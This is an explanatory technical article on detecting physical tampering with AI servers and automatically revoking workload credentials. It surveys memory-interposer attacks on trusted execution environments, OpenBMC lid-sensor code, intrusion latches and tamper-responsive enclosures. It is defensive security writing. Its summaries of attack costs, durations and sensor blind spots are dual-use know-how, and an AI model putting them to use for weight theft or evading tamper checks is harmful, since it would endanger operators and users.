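# Physical tamper detection for AI servers and the automatic revocation of workload identity

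## AI servers and the risk from physical access

Physical tamper detection uses sensors to report tamper events, which are signs that someone may have opened a machine's case, altered a part or connected to a port reserved for engineers. A workload identity is a credential that proves to other services which program is contacting them. Security engineers can link the two so that when a sensor on an AI server reports a tamper event, other systems withdraw the credentials of the programs on that server. Those programs then lose their access to keys, data and the network.

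Banks have long kept cryptographic keys in hardware modules that erase them when someone breaks the casing, and many payment terminals do the same with their secrets. An AI server is harder to guard this way because it is large, its parts come from many manufacturers, and technicians open it for ordinary repairs.

### Inside the machine

An AI server is a computer that trains large models or runs them for users (inference). It is a metal case bolted into a rack or, in newer designs, a thin tray that slides in beside others. One or two general-purpose processors (CPUs) run the operating system and move data, while several accelerators, usually graphics processors (GPUs), do the arithmetic. A model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which sit in the accelerators' memory while the model runs. The weights usually get there through the server's main memory, which is on removable circuit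 boards called DIMMs. Anyone who opens the server can pull out a DIMM by hand, and most of the attacks described below used the DIMM slots.

The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small separate computer that monitors and manages the server. It runs whenever the machine has power, even if the main processors are off. Operators use it to restart the server remotely, update it, and read its temperatures, fans and, if it has one, lid switch. The root of trust is the chip or circuit whose keys and first code every later check relies on. Accelerators can have their own. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) draws on a RAND report to describe the one in Nvidia's H100, where the maker fuses keys onto the GPU so that it starts only with validly signed firmware (the low-level code that runs a component).

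The most obvious target for an intruder with physical access to an AI server is the model's weights. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) puts each leading developer's spending at hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and a stolen copy gives the thief the product of that spending without the developer's monitoring or usage rules. Users' prompts and documents pass through the same memory, so an intruder could want those too. Signing keys are a less obvious target but may be the worst loss, because a thief can go on using them after leaving the building. Someone who can write to memory or replace firmware may also be able to change the model's answers without any user noticing.

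### An inference server and its credential

A company running an inference server in a data centre might store the model's weights on disk only in encrypted form and keep the key in a separate key service on the network. The program that answers users runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor that shields code and data from the rest of the machine, including the operating system and the hypervisor (the software that divides one computer into several virtual ones). Intel sells SGX, which protects parts of an application, and TDX, which protects whole virtual machines. AMD's version is SEV-SNP, and Nvidia's is called Confidential Computing.

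Before the key service releases the key to the weights, the program has to show a credential. It gets one as follows:

1. At power-on the root of trust checks the first firmware, and each stage of the start-up takes a cryptographic fingerprint, or measurement, of the next.
2. The TEE signs its measurements with a key that should never leave the processor. These signed measurements are the evidence, and the procedure as a whole is attestation: a signed account of a machine's identity and state that a remote party can check.
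3. A verifier, a service elsewhere on the network, compares the evidence with expected values and gives a verdict.
4. If the verdict is good, an identity service issues the workload identity. Under SPIFFE, an open standard for such credentials, this is a short-lived document called an SVID.
5. The program presents the SVID to the key service, receives the key and decrypts the weights inside the TEE.

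The key service accepts an SVID without examining the server. The SVID rests on a verdict, which in turn rests on a signature made with a secret inside one chip. In the basic form described here, none of these steps detects whether someone has opened the server.

### Why memory encryption does not settle the matter

TEEs encrypt what they write to main memory, but in practice the encrypted data has a pattern when it should look random. A person can see this pattern with a probe on the memory bus, the wiring between the processor and the DIMMs.

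When a processor writes data $P$ to address $a$ under the key $K$, it stores the ciphertext $C = E_K(a, P)$. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for reducing the damage from physical attacks, explains that current trusted execution environments (TEEs) use forms of AES encryption in which the ciphertext depends only on the key, the address and the data, so writing the same data to the same address produces the same ciphertext until the key changes. An observer cannot decrypt $C$ directly but can see when a ciphertext repeats, which may be enough to identify the data if it could take only a few values.

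The formula also has no term for time, so it does not provide the property cryptographers call freshness. An old ciphertext at address $a$ still decrypts to valid old data, and the processor cannot detect that newer data should be there.

The earlier SGX of desktop machines encrypted memory more securely, because it mixed in a value that changed at every write. But it could protect only 512 MB of memory, and *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) attributes the weaker scheme to the wish to raise that figure to 1 TB. A large model would not fit in 512 MB, so returning to the old design would not work for AI servers. Intel has also indicated that it cannot change the encryption engine of existing processors through microcode, the updatable code inside a CPU, so an update would not fix them either.

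### The memory attacks of 2024 to 2026

BadRAM (2024) exploited the small configuration chip on each DIMM, which stores the module's capacity. A false capacity can make two addresses refer to the same memory, which gave attackers a second route to data that SEV-SNP should have kept from the host. The technique worked on DDR4 and DDR5, the two recent generations of server memory. According to *AMD VM security tools can be bypassed*, a press report, AMD tracked the flaw under a public vulnerability number with a medium severity score of 5.4 and released firmware fixes to server makers. AMD also recommended good physical security and modules that lock the configuration chip.

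The attacks of 2025 used interposers, small circuit boards that sit between the memory and the processor and watch the traffic or interfere with it. Researchers had earlier put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000. KU Leuven, the Belgian university behind Battering RAM, priced its device at less than 50 euros. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) put that device and the one for WireTap, an attack from Georgia Tech and Purdue, between $50 and $1,000. TEE.fail extended WireTap to DDR5 with second-hand equipment. DDRop followed in September 2026, and De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) describe it in *DDRop* as a compact board that makes writes to memory disappear. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* gives its cost.

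| Attack | Platforms | Stated cost | Access needed | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX, DDR4 | about $1,000 | direct access to the memory bus | a way to SGX attestation keys |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, DDR4 | under €50 | limited access to the motherboard | on Intel, read and write access to SGX-protected memory |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 | under $1,000 | the memory bus, plus control of the operating system | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from an AMD confidential virtual machine |
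| DDRop (2026) | Intel TDX and SGX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 | under $200 | brief access, plus control of the server's software | on TDX, control of protected virtual machines and forged attestation; less on AMD |

TEE.fail is the most instructive of these for the inference server. Chuang and colleagues extracted an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine in good standing, and could then sign evidence for software running outside any TEE. They also passed off an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. If an intruder took the inference server's key this way, a verifier that relies on the signature alone would approve a machine anywhere in the world that used the key. The identity service would then issue a genuine SVID and the key service would release the key to the weights, with every component working as designed. Stopping this would require both cancelling the opened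 server's SVIDs and making the verifier reject that chip's attestation key.

An intruder could carry out a physical attack during a routine maintenance visit. A report quoted by Schneier (2025) in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* describes a three-minute attack, and *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, estimates that TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes. According to KU Leuven, data-centre maintenance staff are among those who could carry out Battering RAM, and the attack need not leave a trace. Older DDR5 interposers slowed the memory bus, which made them easier to notice, but De Meulemeester and colleagues report that DDRop runs at full speed and can be installed within minutes. Running at full speed removes one of the few clues available from inside the machine, which strengthens the case for a sensor that detects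 when the server is opened.

### The vendors' answer

Intel and AMD have mostly replied that their products do not promise protection against physical attacks of this kind. Intel declined to issue a vulnerability number for WireTap or Battering RAM, and its *TEE.fail* (2025) left that position unchanged for the newer processors. Intel does offer an integrity mode on its 5th-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 chips that gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM, and it advises anyone relying on a server to understand how well the owner physically protects it. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no mitigations for TEE.fail. Both companies responded to DDRop in the same way. The RAND report that Ansari cites found that the protections on Nvidia's H100 do not protect the GPU's operation from physical attack.

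Chip vendors show some signs of responding to physical attacks. AMD's August 2026 advisory, *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, lists fixes for a physical attack on its security processor, even though AMD classes the attack as outside its threat model. An out-of-scope attack can therefore still get a patch, at least where the fault lies in firmware. AMD has also announced chips with a built-in layer that senses tampering, but these are adaptive chips for uses such as defence and networking, not the CPUs of AI servers, and TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* dates the first samples to the second half of 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel will drop SGX after its coming Diamond Rapids generation and concentrate on TDX. That change does not solve the problem of physical attacks, since TEE.fail and DDRop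 both broke TDX.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the technology, defends excluding physical attacks from the threat model. In today's clouds, the company that runs the hypervisor usually also houses the hardware, so the model distrusts that company as the hypervisor's operator but trusts it as the hardware's custodian. On this reading, the recent attacks only confirm that physical attacks belong outside the threat model. Schneier disagrees, arguing that physical access is exactly the threat that secure enclaves are supposed to address. Chuang and colleagues point out that many applications use TEEs precisely to avoid trusting the operator.

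This disagreement depends largely on the customer. A large cloud provider with guarded sites can fairly say that it supplies the physical protection itself. Excluding physical attacks is harder to justify elsewhere. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026), a design for protecting models on devices at the edge of the network, also lists TEE.fail and Battering RAM as out of scope, although such devices are often unguarded.

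How useful a lid sensor is also depends on whether the operator is trusted. For a company guarding its own weights against thieves and rogue technicians, an alarm to its own security staff is useful. A customer who distrusts the operator gains almost nothing from a switch that reports to the operator's BMC, and needs a signed report that the operator cannot suppress or rewrite.

A tamper sensor would still be useful alongside other remedies. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation vouch for the machines it houses, and some operators of TEE networks are adopting location checks or lists of approved CPUs. These measures help against an attacker who runs a server at home, but not against a technician who opens an approved machine in an approved building.

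### Whom a lid sensor could stop

Some attacks need no physical access to the machine. *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on SEV-SNP that lets a malicious hypervisor read and change a protected virtual machine's memory or forge attestation reports. Fabricked, an earlier attack on the same AMD technology, also needed no physical access and succeeded every time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*. The technique behind BadRAM no longer always requires opening the machine. Help Net Security's *Windows 11’s strongest security defenses can be bypassed without a screwdriver* (2026) describes a version that a script can carry out, although the researchers showed it on consumer PCs and not on servers.

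Ansari's feasibility study of hardware mechanisms for AI governance divides adversaries into three tiers, which are a useful scale for attackers who might open a server's case. His adversaries are owners who attack their own chips to escape regulation, so their motives differ from those of a thief in somebody else's data centre, but their resources are similar enough for the scale to apply. Ansari does not assess lid sensors, so what one could do against each tier is inferred from his descriptions.

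Tier 1 consists of commercial actors who want to avoid licence costs or reporting duties. Ansari expects them to rely mostly on logical attacks, either altering firmware where start-up checks are weak or rearranging workloads to fool a classifier. A lid sensor would miss nearly all of these. It could plausibly deter the physical attacks that remain, because a firm or contractor with a business to lose has reason to fear a record of the opening. But the prices in the table above are hard to reconcile with where Ansari places physical attacks, since cost alone no longer keeps Tier 1 actors from opening the case. Chuang and colleagues built their device with tweezers and simple soldering irons, and hobbyists could do the same.

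Tier 2 covers well-resourced non-state actors in permissive jurisdictions. Physical attacks are realistic but selective at this tier, using commercially available tools that read secrets from a chip's power use or disturb its voltage at a chosen moment. A lid sensor is most useful here because the attacker generally has to open the server. A working sensor would detect this, but its alert must leave the machine before the attacker can block it. A patient team might also buy the same model of server, study the lid switch and learn to hold it closed.

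Tier 3 consists of nation states, which have laboratories that can cut open a chip and edit its circuits. Ansari points out that this does not scale to thousands of chips, and he regards a back door inserted during design or manufacture as the more serious threat. A sensor might detect the removal of a board on its way to the laboratory, but it would miss a back door that was already in the hardware when the sensor was armed. A state that controls the data centre also controls whoever receives the alarm. Ansari therefore asks only that an attack leave evidence that inspectors can find later, as in the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections. A lid sensor can contribute to that evidence but cannot supply it alone. O'Gara and colleagues still count robust protection against well-resourced physical attackers among the open problems.

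### From an opened lid to a withdrawn credential

An automatic response to someone opening the inference server's lid requires six linked steps, and a failure in any one of them can make the others ineffective.

1. A sensor registers that the lid has moved.
2. A circuit or controller keeps a record of it. If the server was off at the time, this takes an intrusion latch, a small battery-powered circuit that remembers the opening until the machine starts again.
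3. The record becomes part of the evidence that the server signs, so that a remote party can rely on it.
4. The verifier reaches a verdict. It may refuse the server outright, or refuse it only the most valuable keys.
5. Revocation follows: the identity service declares the SVID invalid before it expires, and the key service turns the program away. The time from the tamper event until the last affected credential stops working is the exposure window. Revocation cannot take back a key that the program already holds in memory, so a complete response also has to erase that copy.
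6. Recovery begins when someone inspects the server and decides whether the event was an intrusion or only a repair that nobody had announced. Only then can the operator re-arm the sensor and return the machine to trusted service.

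## How a lid-open sensor detects and records an opening

The simplest tamper sensor in a server is a mechanical switch that the closed lid presses. The switch only makes or breaks a circuit, so the BMC has to turn that change into a record that other systems can use.

The clearest public account of this step comes from OpenBMC, an open-source project that writes BMC firmware. Its lid-switch program is in *ChassisIntrusionSensor.cpp* (2018), which developers have kept revising. The *Intrusion Detection Guide*, an unofficial tutorial last updated in April 2026, adds the wiring and the battery-backed parts that the official code leaves out. It is a weaker source because its walkthrough runs in an emulator and nobody has checked its latch circuit in a real board layout.

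### The switch and its wiring

In the tutorial's design, one side of the switch connects to ground and the other to an input pin on the BMC chip. A resistor of about 40 kΩ inside the chip connects the same pin to a 3.3-volt supply. While the lid is on, the switch is closed, the pin sits at ground and the BMC reads a 0. When someone lifts the lid, the switch opens, the resistor pulls the pin up to 3.3 volts and the BMC reads a 1. Engineers call this arrangement normally closed because the circuit is complete until the lid is lifted.

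A broken wire, a corroded connector or a bad solder joint also interrupts the circuit, so the BMC reads a 1 and reports an intrusion. The operator gets a false alarm, sends someone to look and finds the fault. With the opposite wiring, the switch would complete the circuit only when the lid came off, so a broken wire would leave the pin at its "closed" reading even when the lid was open. Normally-closed wiring causes some false alarms but avoids that silent failure. It does not help if the switch jams in the closed position, so operators still need to test the sensor occasionally by opening the lid.

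A test opening also catches configuration mistakes, such as an inverted signal. OpenBMC's code treats a reading of 1 as an intrusion, which matches the wiring above. Following the tutorial's instruction to invert the signal would therefore make the official code report a closed lid as an intrusion and an open lid as normal.

### From the input pin to a log entry

When the switch connects directly to an input pin, an opening passes through OpenBMC's software as follows:

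1. The lid lifts and the reading on the pin changes from 0 to 1.
2. The Linux kernel on the BMC detects the change and wakes the intrusion program.
3. The program reads the pin and compares the result with the last value it stored. If nothing has changed, it stops there.
4. If the value is new, the program changes the chassis status from "Normal" to "HardwareIntrusion".
5. It writes a journal entry, "Chassis intrusion assert event", with an identifier that marks it as a detected chassis intrusion.
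6. The BMC's web server shows the new status to management software over the network. Xu, in *redfish*, added this display and confirmed that it read "HardwareIntrusion" when the sensor tripped.

Alerting a person also requires management software that reads the status or the log and notifies someone. The program writes its entry at the journal's informational level, so a log collector that keeps only warnings and errors could discard the record of an opened server.

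A switch can flicker when someone bumps the rack or the lid settles. Firmware can filter this out by waiting until the new reading has lasted for a minimum time, which is called debouncing. The tutorial sets that time to five seconds and describes it as OpenBMC's default, but the official file has no such step. OpenBMC's change log does mention a debounce timer for the intrusion sensor, but that timer delays the program's search for newly configured sensors and has no effect on the switch. A manufacturer that wants to filter out flickers therefore has to add debouncing itself, and a five-second setting would also ignore any real opening shorter than five seconds.

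The program can also get its reading from a hardware monitoring chip. Linux has a standard file for this, proposed by Delvare, which contains 0 for "OK" and 1 for a detected intrusion. The AST2600, a BMC chip made by Aspeed, has an intrusion status bit that Linux can present through this file. According to OpenBMC's *intrusionsensor*, software has to clear the bit after every reading to learn the current state. The program therefore reads the file once a second and writes a zero back each time.

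Either method is fast compared with the attacks described earlier, which take about 3 to 15 minutes. If the BMC registers an opening within a second or so, most of that time remains for the later steps. Slow detection is therefore unlikely to cause a long exposure window, at least while the server has power.

The code handles failed readings less safely than the wiring handles broken wires. If the program cannot read the monitoring chip, it logs an error, waits five seconds and tries again, but leaves the old status in place. A server can therefore keep showing "Normal" after its sensor has stopped responding. An automatic response based on this status should also check for the error messages.

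A sensor may not work even if the firmware includes code for it. OpenBMC's file contains a third method, which reads an intrusion bit in the chipset on Intel server boards. In 2022 a developer asked the project's mailing list how the BMC should clear that bit, since the documentation seemed to give it read-only access. Bills (2022), of Intel, replied in *Intrusion sensor problem on Lewisburg C621* that the company had apparently never got the sensor fully working and did not support it on any of its platforms. He asked whether to delete the code, which was still there in a February 2025 revision.

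### How Redfish and IPMI represent an opening

Redfish is a standard for managing servers over a network, published by the industry body DMTF. It gives management software one format for the lid sensor on any make of server. *Chassis.v1 28 0*, the part of the standard that describes a server's case, defines three states for the sensor.

| State | Meaning in the Redfish schema | Use in OpenBMC |
|---|---|---|
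| Normal | No physical security condition at present | The starting value, and the value after closing or re-arming |
| HardwareIntrusion | A door, lock or other protective mechanism is in an insecure state | Set when the lid switch opens |
| TamperingDetected | Physical tampering with the monitored equipment | Never set by the intrusion program |

OpenBMC's internal interface includes all three values because Ly copied them from the Redfish schema in *Chassis.Intrusion*. The tutorial uses the third, "TamperingDetected", for an opening that happened while the power was off, but that is its author's choice. The official program never reports this value, so a verifier that waited for it would wait forever on a server running only that program.

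The schema also allows an empty value and does not require a server to have the sensor. A verifier needs a rule for both cases, since a missing reading is no evidence that the lid stayed shut. A server may have several switches, and DMTF now lets a manufacturer combine their readings into a single state. DMTF has also retired the field that gave the sensor's number, so an operator may not be able to tell from the combined state alone which panel moved.

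In Redfish's Automatic mode, the sensor's status returns to "Normal" once the condition has passed. In Manual mode, it stays at "HardwareIntrusion" until someone writes "Normal" to the field. OpenBMC's configuration code uses Automatic unless the manufacturer chooses otherwise.

The choice of mode can determine whether a status check detects a brief opening. Suppose a technician opens the inference server for thirty seconds and the management software checks its status once a minute. In Automatic mode, the software could easily find "Normal" at the checks before and after the opening, and only the log would show it. In Manual mode, the status would still be "HardwareIntrusion" at the next check. Any system that withdraws credentials on a lid event should therefore use Manual mode or act on log entries as they arrive.

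Manual mode also has a gap, because "Normal" means that someone has reset the sensor, and the lid may still be off. Ly's tests in *intrusionsensor*, run on a server platform from the chip maker Ampere, show this. Ly opened the cover, closed it and opened it again, and the status stayed at "HardwareIntrusion" throughout. A reset then changed it to "Normal" while the cover was still open, and closing the cover afterwards made no difference. The log entry for the reset doesn't include a name, so an operator who wants to know who re-armed a server, and whether they inspected it first, has to keep that record elsewhere. Attestation addresses the separate question of whether an outside party can believe the BMC's report.

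Many data centres also use IPMI, an older management standard. According to the tutorial, IPMI's standard sensor type for physical security, number 05h, can represent a lid switch without any extension. OpenBMC's change log shows that the software also records "LAN leash" events, which concern the server's network cable, as physical security events. An unplugged cable is weak evidence of tampering, but it may be the first sign that someone is taking a server out of its rack.

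### Openings while the power is off

If someone unplugs the server before lifting the lid, the BMC has no power and cannot detect the opening. Checking the switch at the next start does not reveal the opening if the lid is back on by then.

An intrusion latch fills this gap. The tutorial builds one from two logic gates, each of which holds the other in its current state. Opening the lid flips the pair, and it stays flipped after the lid closes. A coin cell keeps the gates powered. The tutorial's target for the current they draw is under 5 microamperes, and a common CR2032 cell holds about 220 milliampere-hours, so at the full 5 microamperes

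$$t = \frac{220\ \text{mAh}}{0.005\ \text{mA}} = 44{,}000\ \text{hours} \approx 5\ \text{years}.$$

If leakage on the board doubled the current, the cell would last two and a half years. These figures apply to a server in storage. When the server is plugged in, the latch runs mainly on the 3.3-volt standby supply, so the 3-volt cell hardly drains and mostly just ages.

At the next start, the BMC reads the latch and clears it in a fixed order:

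1. It reads the latch before it begins to watch the live switch.
2. If the latch has flipped, the BMC records the tamper event first, so that a crash during the next step cannot lose it.
3. It sends the latch a reset pulse.
4. Before ending the pulse, it reads the latch again. If the latch is still set, someone has the lid open at that moment, and the BMC records a live intrusion as well.
5. It then starts watching the switch as usual.

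The second reading covers a gap of about ten milliseconds in which the reset could otherwise erase a new opening.

A latch records only that the lid has opened at least once since the last reset, not when, how many times or for how long. The start of the inference server's exposure window is therefore uncertain. If the operator last reset the latch on Monday and the server restarts on Friday with the latch set, the operator may have to treat everything since Monday as suspect, unless the server's logs narrow the period. Opening a running server also sets the latch, so the same opening can appear once in the live log and again after the next restart.

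### Detecting a removed battery

The latch loses its stored state if someone removes the coin cell or the cell fails, so the BMC must also check whether the cell has powered the latch without interruption. The tutorial uses two detectors for this. One is a small circuit that runs while the machine has standby power. It compares the cell's voltage with a fixed threshold and signals the BMC when the voltage falls below it. The BMC ignores changes shorter than 250 milliseconds because the voltages fluctuate when power first comes on.

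To cover periods when the machine is unplugged, the tutorial's design uses a small block of memory in the BMC chip that the coin cell keeps alive. The BMC stores a random 16-byte number and a checksum there, and keeps a fingerprint of the number, computed with a secret key, on its disk. At the next start, it checks whether the number is intact and still matches the fingerprint. If the cell has been out, the memory will usually contain all zeros or all ones, and the BMC records a battery removal. It then writes a new random number, and does so again every 15 minutes and at each orderly shutdown. A fixed value would be much weaker, because anyone who knew it could put it back. According to the tutorial, the check fails against an intruder who can both read that memory and compute valid fingerprints.

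A battery-removal event should probably count as a tamper event even when the latch shows no opening, because a latch that has lost power can't show whether the lid was opened. This adds false alarms, since a battery that runs down with age produces the same result as one that someone removed. According to the tutorial, a BMC that can't update its stored fingerprint will also report a removal at every restart.

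Redfish's physical-security record has no field for a missing battery, so the tutorial uses a log entry with critical severity. IPMI has no standard code for it either, so the tutorial uses a code from the range reserved for manufacturers. Monitoring software must be configured to interpret that code.

The tutorial explains the principle well, but its circuits need correcting before anyone builds them. Two gates of the type it specifies reset when their reset line goes low, while its instructions drive the line high. Its own table also shows the voltage detector giving the same signal for a cell at 2.5 volts as for a missing one. With the extra resistor that the table leaves out, even a healthy 3-volt cell would produce only 0.94 volts at the detector, just under the 1-volt threshold, and the BMC would report the cell as removed.

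### What a server does after the sensor trips

OpenBMC's program only writes the log entry and changes the status, but a manufacturer or operator can add stronger responses. Management software can alert the security staff. The start-up firmware can refuse to load the operating system until an administrator enters a password. It can also clear the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that stores keys, so that a disk that depends on those keys stays locked until somebody supplies a recovery key. The effect of each response depends on whether the server was running when the lid came off.

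| Response | Server opened while running | Server opened while off |
|---|---|---|
| Log entry | The program keeps its weights, keys and SVID | The entry appears at the next start, if there is a latch |
| Alert to staff | The same, until someone acts | The alert goes out at the next start |
| Refusal to boot | No effect until the next restart | The server stays out of service until an administrator approves it |
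| Clearing the TPM at start-up | No effect until the next restart | The stored keys are gone before any program can use them |

Refusing to boot and clearing the TPM suit a laptop, which its owner often switches off and sometimes leaves unattended. They do much less for an inference server that runs around the clock with decrypted weights already in memory. If someone opens the server while it is running, the useful response has to come from outside the machine, through the services that accept its credentials.

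The United States standards institute NIST included a laptop example, HP Inc.'s TamperLock, in a project on checking computers for tampering. *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Diamond, Grayson and colleagues, 2022) lists it with two EliteBook laptops among HP Inc.'s contributions. This shows that tamper protection is available in business computers, but it is not evidence about AI servers.

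Some servers come with a lid switch. Hitachi Vantara's *Hitachi Advanced Server HA800 G6 Series Compute Security* (2025) lists a chassis intrusion detection switch for a range of servers that use iLO, Hewlett Packard Enterprise's BMC. The guide covers the switch in its chapter on supply-chain security, next to certificates that record a server's original parts, and has a separate chapter on physical access. This suggests the company sees the switch at least partly as a check on what happens to a server in transit. The guide also describes a maintenance switch that can turn off iLO's security, which is another reason to record who has opened the lid.

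Public code gives only partial answers for AI hardware. *ARM* (Wang, 2025), a proposed addition to the Linux kernel, shows that the BMC in Meta's Clemente compute tray uses the AST2600. That chip has an intrusion status bit, but the bit is useful only if the tray has a switch and the manufacturer has connected it. Given Intel's experience with its chipset sensor, an operator would be wise to test each model by opening the lid and watching the log.

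### What a lid switch cannot detect

A lid switch does not detect anything done from outside the case. Servers have USB ports and often a service port for the BMC, and someone can plug into either without touching the lid. Hitachi Vantara's guide lists USB security, the iLO Service Port and a front panel lock as separate items, for this or a similar reason. Ports reserved for engineers need their own controls, which a later section covers.

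Removable parts pose a similar problem. Technicians can pull drives and power supplies out of many servers with the lid in place. In a rack-scale system, they can slide out a whole compute tray, which cuts its power, and carry it to a bench. If someone then opens the tray, only a latch will record it. Redfish offers some help at the rack level. DMTF's schema can report whether a rack's front and rear doors are open, closed or locked, and a newer setting lets an operator prepare equipment for removal. A tray that disappears without that preparation is worth investigating, although a power fault could also be the cause.

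The switch also cannot detect tampering that happened before it was first armed. An intruder could have altered a part at the factory or in a warehouse, and the lid would still close normally. The NIST project addressed this period by having the manufacturer store a signed description of each device's parts and tie it to the device's root of trust. The buyer checks the signature and compares the description with the installed parts before putting the machine into service. Diamond and colleagues tested this first on laptops and then on servers, including a Dell PowerEdge R650 and a Hewlett Packard Enterprise ProLiant DL360, and repeated the check during operation to find swapped components. Some of the tools were only proofs of concept.

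A parts check covers the time before delivery, and a lid switch covers the time after. The parts check might still miss an interposer that someone installed before delivery, because the genuine DIMM stays in place and can still return the correct identification data.

The lid switch stays at "Normal" during an attack over the network. Examples include the software-only attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP described earlier and any theft by someone with a stolen administrator password. A verifier should therefore treat a "Normal" reading as evidence about the lid, not about the software.

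A switch detects only the opening of the panel that presses on it. Detecting an attempt to get through the rest of the case requires a conductive mesh or a sealed enclosure.

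## Enclosures and chips that sense tampering

Hardware security modules, which erase a bank's keys after a break-in, have had enclosures lined with sensors since the 1990s. A module is often a single plug-in card, so the same protection for an AI server would have to cover a much larger volume and let out far more heat.

### Resistance, evidence and response

Tamper-resistant hardware is difficult to get into. For example, manufacturers may bury a circuit board in hard resin (potting) so that an intruder needs more time and better tools, but the resin does not trigger an alert. Tamper-evident hardware shows afterwards that someone has been inside, usually through a seal or coating that deforms permanently. Tamper-responsive hardware has sensors that detect the attempt as it happens and start a response, such as erasing keys.

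A seal works only if somebody inspects it, so automatically revoking the inference server's credentials requires tamper-responsive hardware. Seals can still be enough for other purposes. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes fitting AI accelerators with a processor that checks how developers use them and an enclosure that protects this processor. If inspectors only want to verify past use, a tamper-evident enclosure is enough, because an owner who cheats on a large scale would probably be caught. If the hardware has to enforce a promise about future use, the owner might break in openly, so the enclosure has to disable the accelerator before the owner gets through.

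Product names do not always follow these definitions. AMD calls its new Versal TR chips tamper-resistant, but they contain sensors and will not start after tampering, so they are tamper-responsive in the sense used here.

### The physical levels of FIPS 140-3

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules. Accredited laboratories test products against it, and US and Canadian federal agencies accept the validated ones. NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019) sets up the scheme and its four security levels but takes the detailed requirements from the international standard ISO/IEC 19790. AMD's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024), a primer for builders of such modules, summarises the physical security requirements.

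| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components with a standard protective coating |
| 2 | Tamper-evident protection, and an opaque covering that hides the internal workings |
| 3 | A strong enclosure that detects and responds to tampering at removable covers and doors, and resists probing through openings; numbered or otherwise identifiable seals; protection or testing against abnormal voltage and temperature |
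| 4 | Detection and response over the entire enclosure; built-in protection against abnormal conditions and deliberately induced faults |

The rule most relevant to an AI server, at Level 3, requires the module to immediately erase all its unprotected keys and similar secrets when someone tampers with a removable cover or door. This erasure, called zeroization, is an established precedent for a closed-loop kill switch, which acts on a sensor's signal without a human decision.

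The sensor for such a rule can be simple. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) quotes the security documents for the module behind Amazon's key management service, which was rated Level 3 for physical security. The module has a hard metal case with a removable cover, and an internal switch triggers the erasure. It keeps its keys only in volatile memory, which loses its contents without power. A server's lid switch is a comparable sensor, but OpenBMC only logs the event and changes a status.

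The precedent only partly applies to AI servers. A key module does one job, and its owner can keep a protected backup of the keys and rarely needs to open the case. Technicians open AI servers for ordinary repairs, so the same rule would be triggered far more often and interrupt much more work.

NIST warns that conformance to FIPS 140-3 is not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure, and it leaves the operator responsible for judging the remaining risk. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025) replaced the 2012 edition on which NIST built FIPS 140-3, adding some requirements and removing others. The table above describes the rules as AMD summarised them before that revision.

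### Conductive meshes

A conductive mesh can guard every side of an enclosure. Manufacturers embed a long, thin conductor in the enclosure wall, folded back and forth with only narrow gaps between the folds. A circuit continuously measures the conductor's resistance or capacitance. If a drill or blade cuts the conductor or bridges two parts of it, the reading changes and the circuit erases the keys. A battery runs the circuit when the module has no other power.

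IBM's cryptographic coprocessors are the best-known example. According to IBM, the first model came out in August 1997, and in November 1998 its hardware and basic software received the first Level 4 validation under FIPS 140-1, an earlier version of the standard. Tech Monitor reported IBM's claim that the card, the 4758, erased its secrets when it sensed penetration, radiation, abnormal voltage, or excessive heat or cold. IBM also sold a version with weaker tamper detection, which reached only Level 3. A later Level 3 model relied mainly on a contact under the cover, which guards only the cover, instead of the mesh, which guards the whole enclosure.

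The line has continued for almost three decades. IBM (2023) describes the 4770 as meeting FIPS 140-2 at Level 4. NIST's *Certificate #4079* gives the same level for the earlier 4769, but NIST has moved that certificate to its historical list because of its age, and federal agencies should not base purchases on that list. A buyer therefore needs to check both the level and whether the validation is current.

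The public evidence that meshes work is mostly indirect. Manufacturers keep the details secret and publish no detection rates, so outsiders have to rely on validations and the small number of known breaks. Staat and colleagues knew of no successful real-world attack on a state-of-the-art module. Petrie and Aarne counted four devices validated at the highest level, sold by IBM and Private Machines. They found no public break of either company's current products, although an older IBM coprocessor had been broken. Cheaper devices have done worse. Drimer and colleagues used needle probes to get past the tamper protection of two payment terminals, which allowed them to extract card details and PINs.

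Meshes are expensive mainly because they are difficult to make. IBM's assembly process has several intricate steps and needs intensive quality control. Once a factory has sealed a mesh around a module, nobody can open the module and close it again. That is acceptable for a card that the owner replaces as a unit, but not for a server with removable memory and drives.

A tamper-responsive design also has to erase its data before an intruder can disable the circuit that triggers the erasure. AMD's *Undervoltage-based Static Side-channel Attacks (“Chypnosis”) on FPGAs* describes an attack on programmable chips in which the intruder lowers the supply voltage very quickly. The chip stops operating but its memory keeps its contents, which the intruder can then read without a time limit. Researchers showed that the chip's voltage monitor was too slow to trigger the erasure.

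### Enclosures that generate the key

An enclosure can also protect a key without storing it. Immler and colleagues designed a mesh circuit-board cover whose electrical properties produce the key, as Staat and colleagues explain. Manufacturing differences give each cover its own pattern of capacitances between the conductors. Engineers call such an object a physically unclonable function, or PUF.

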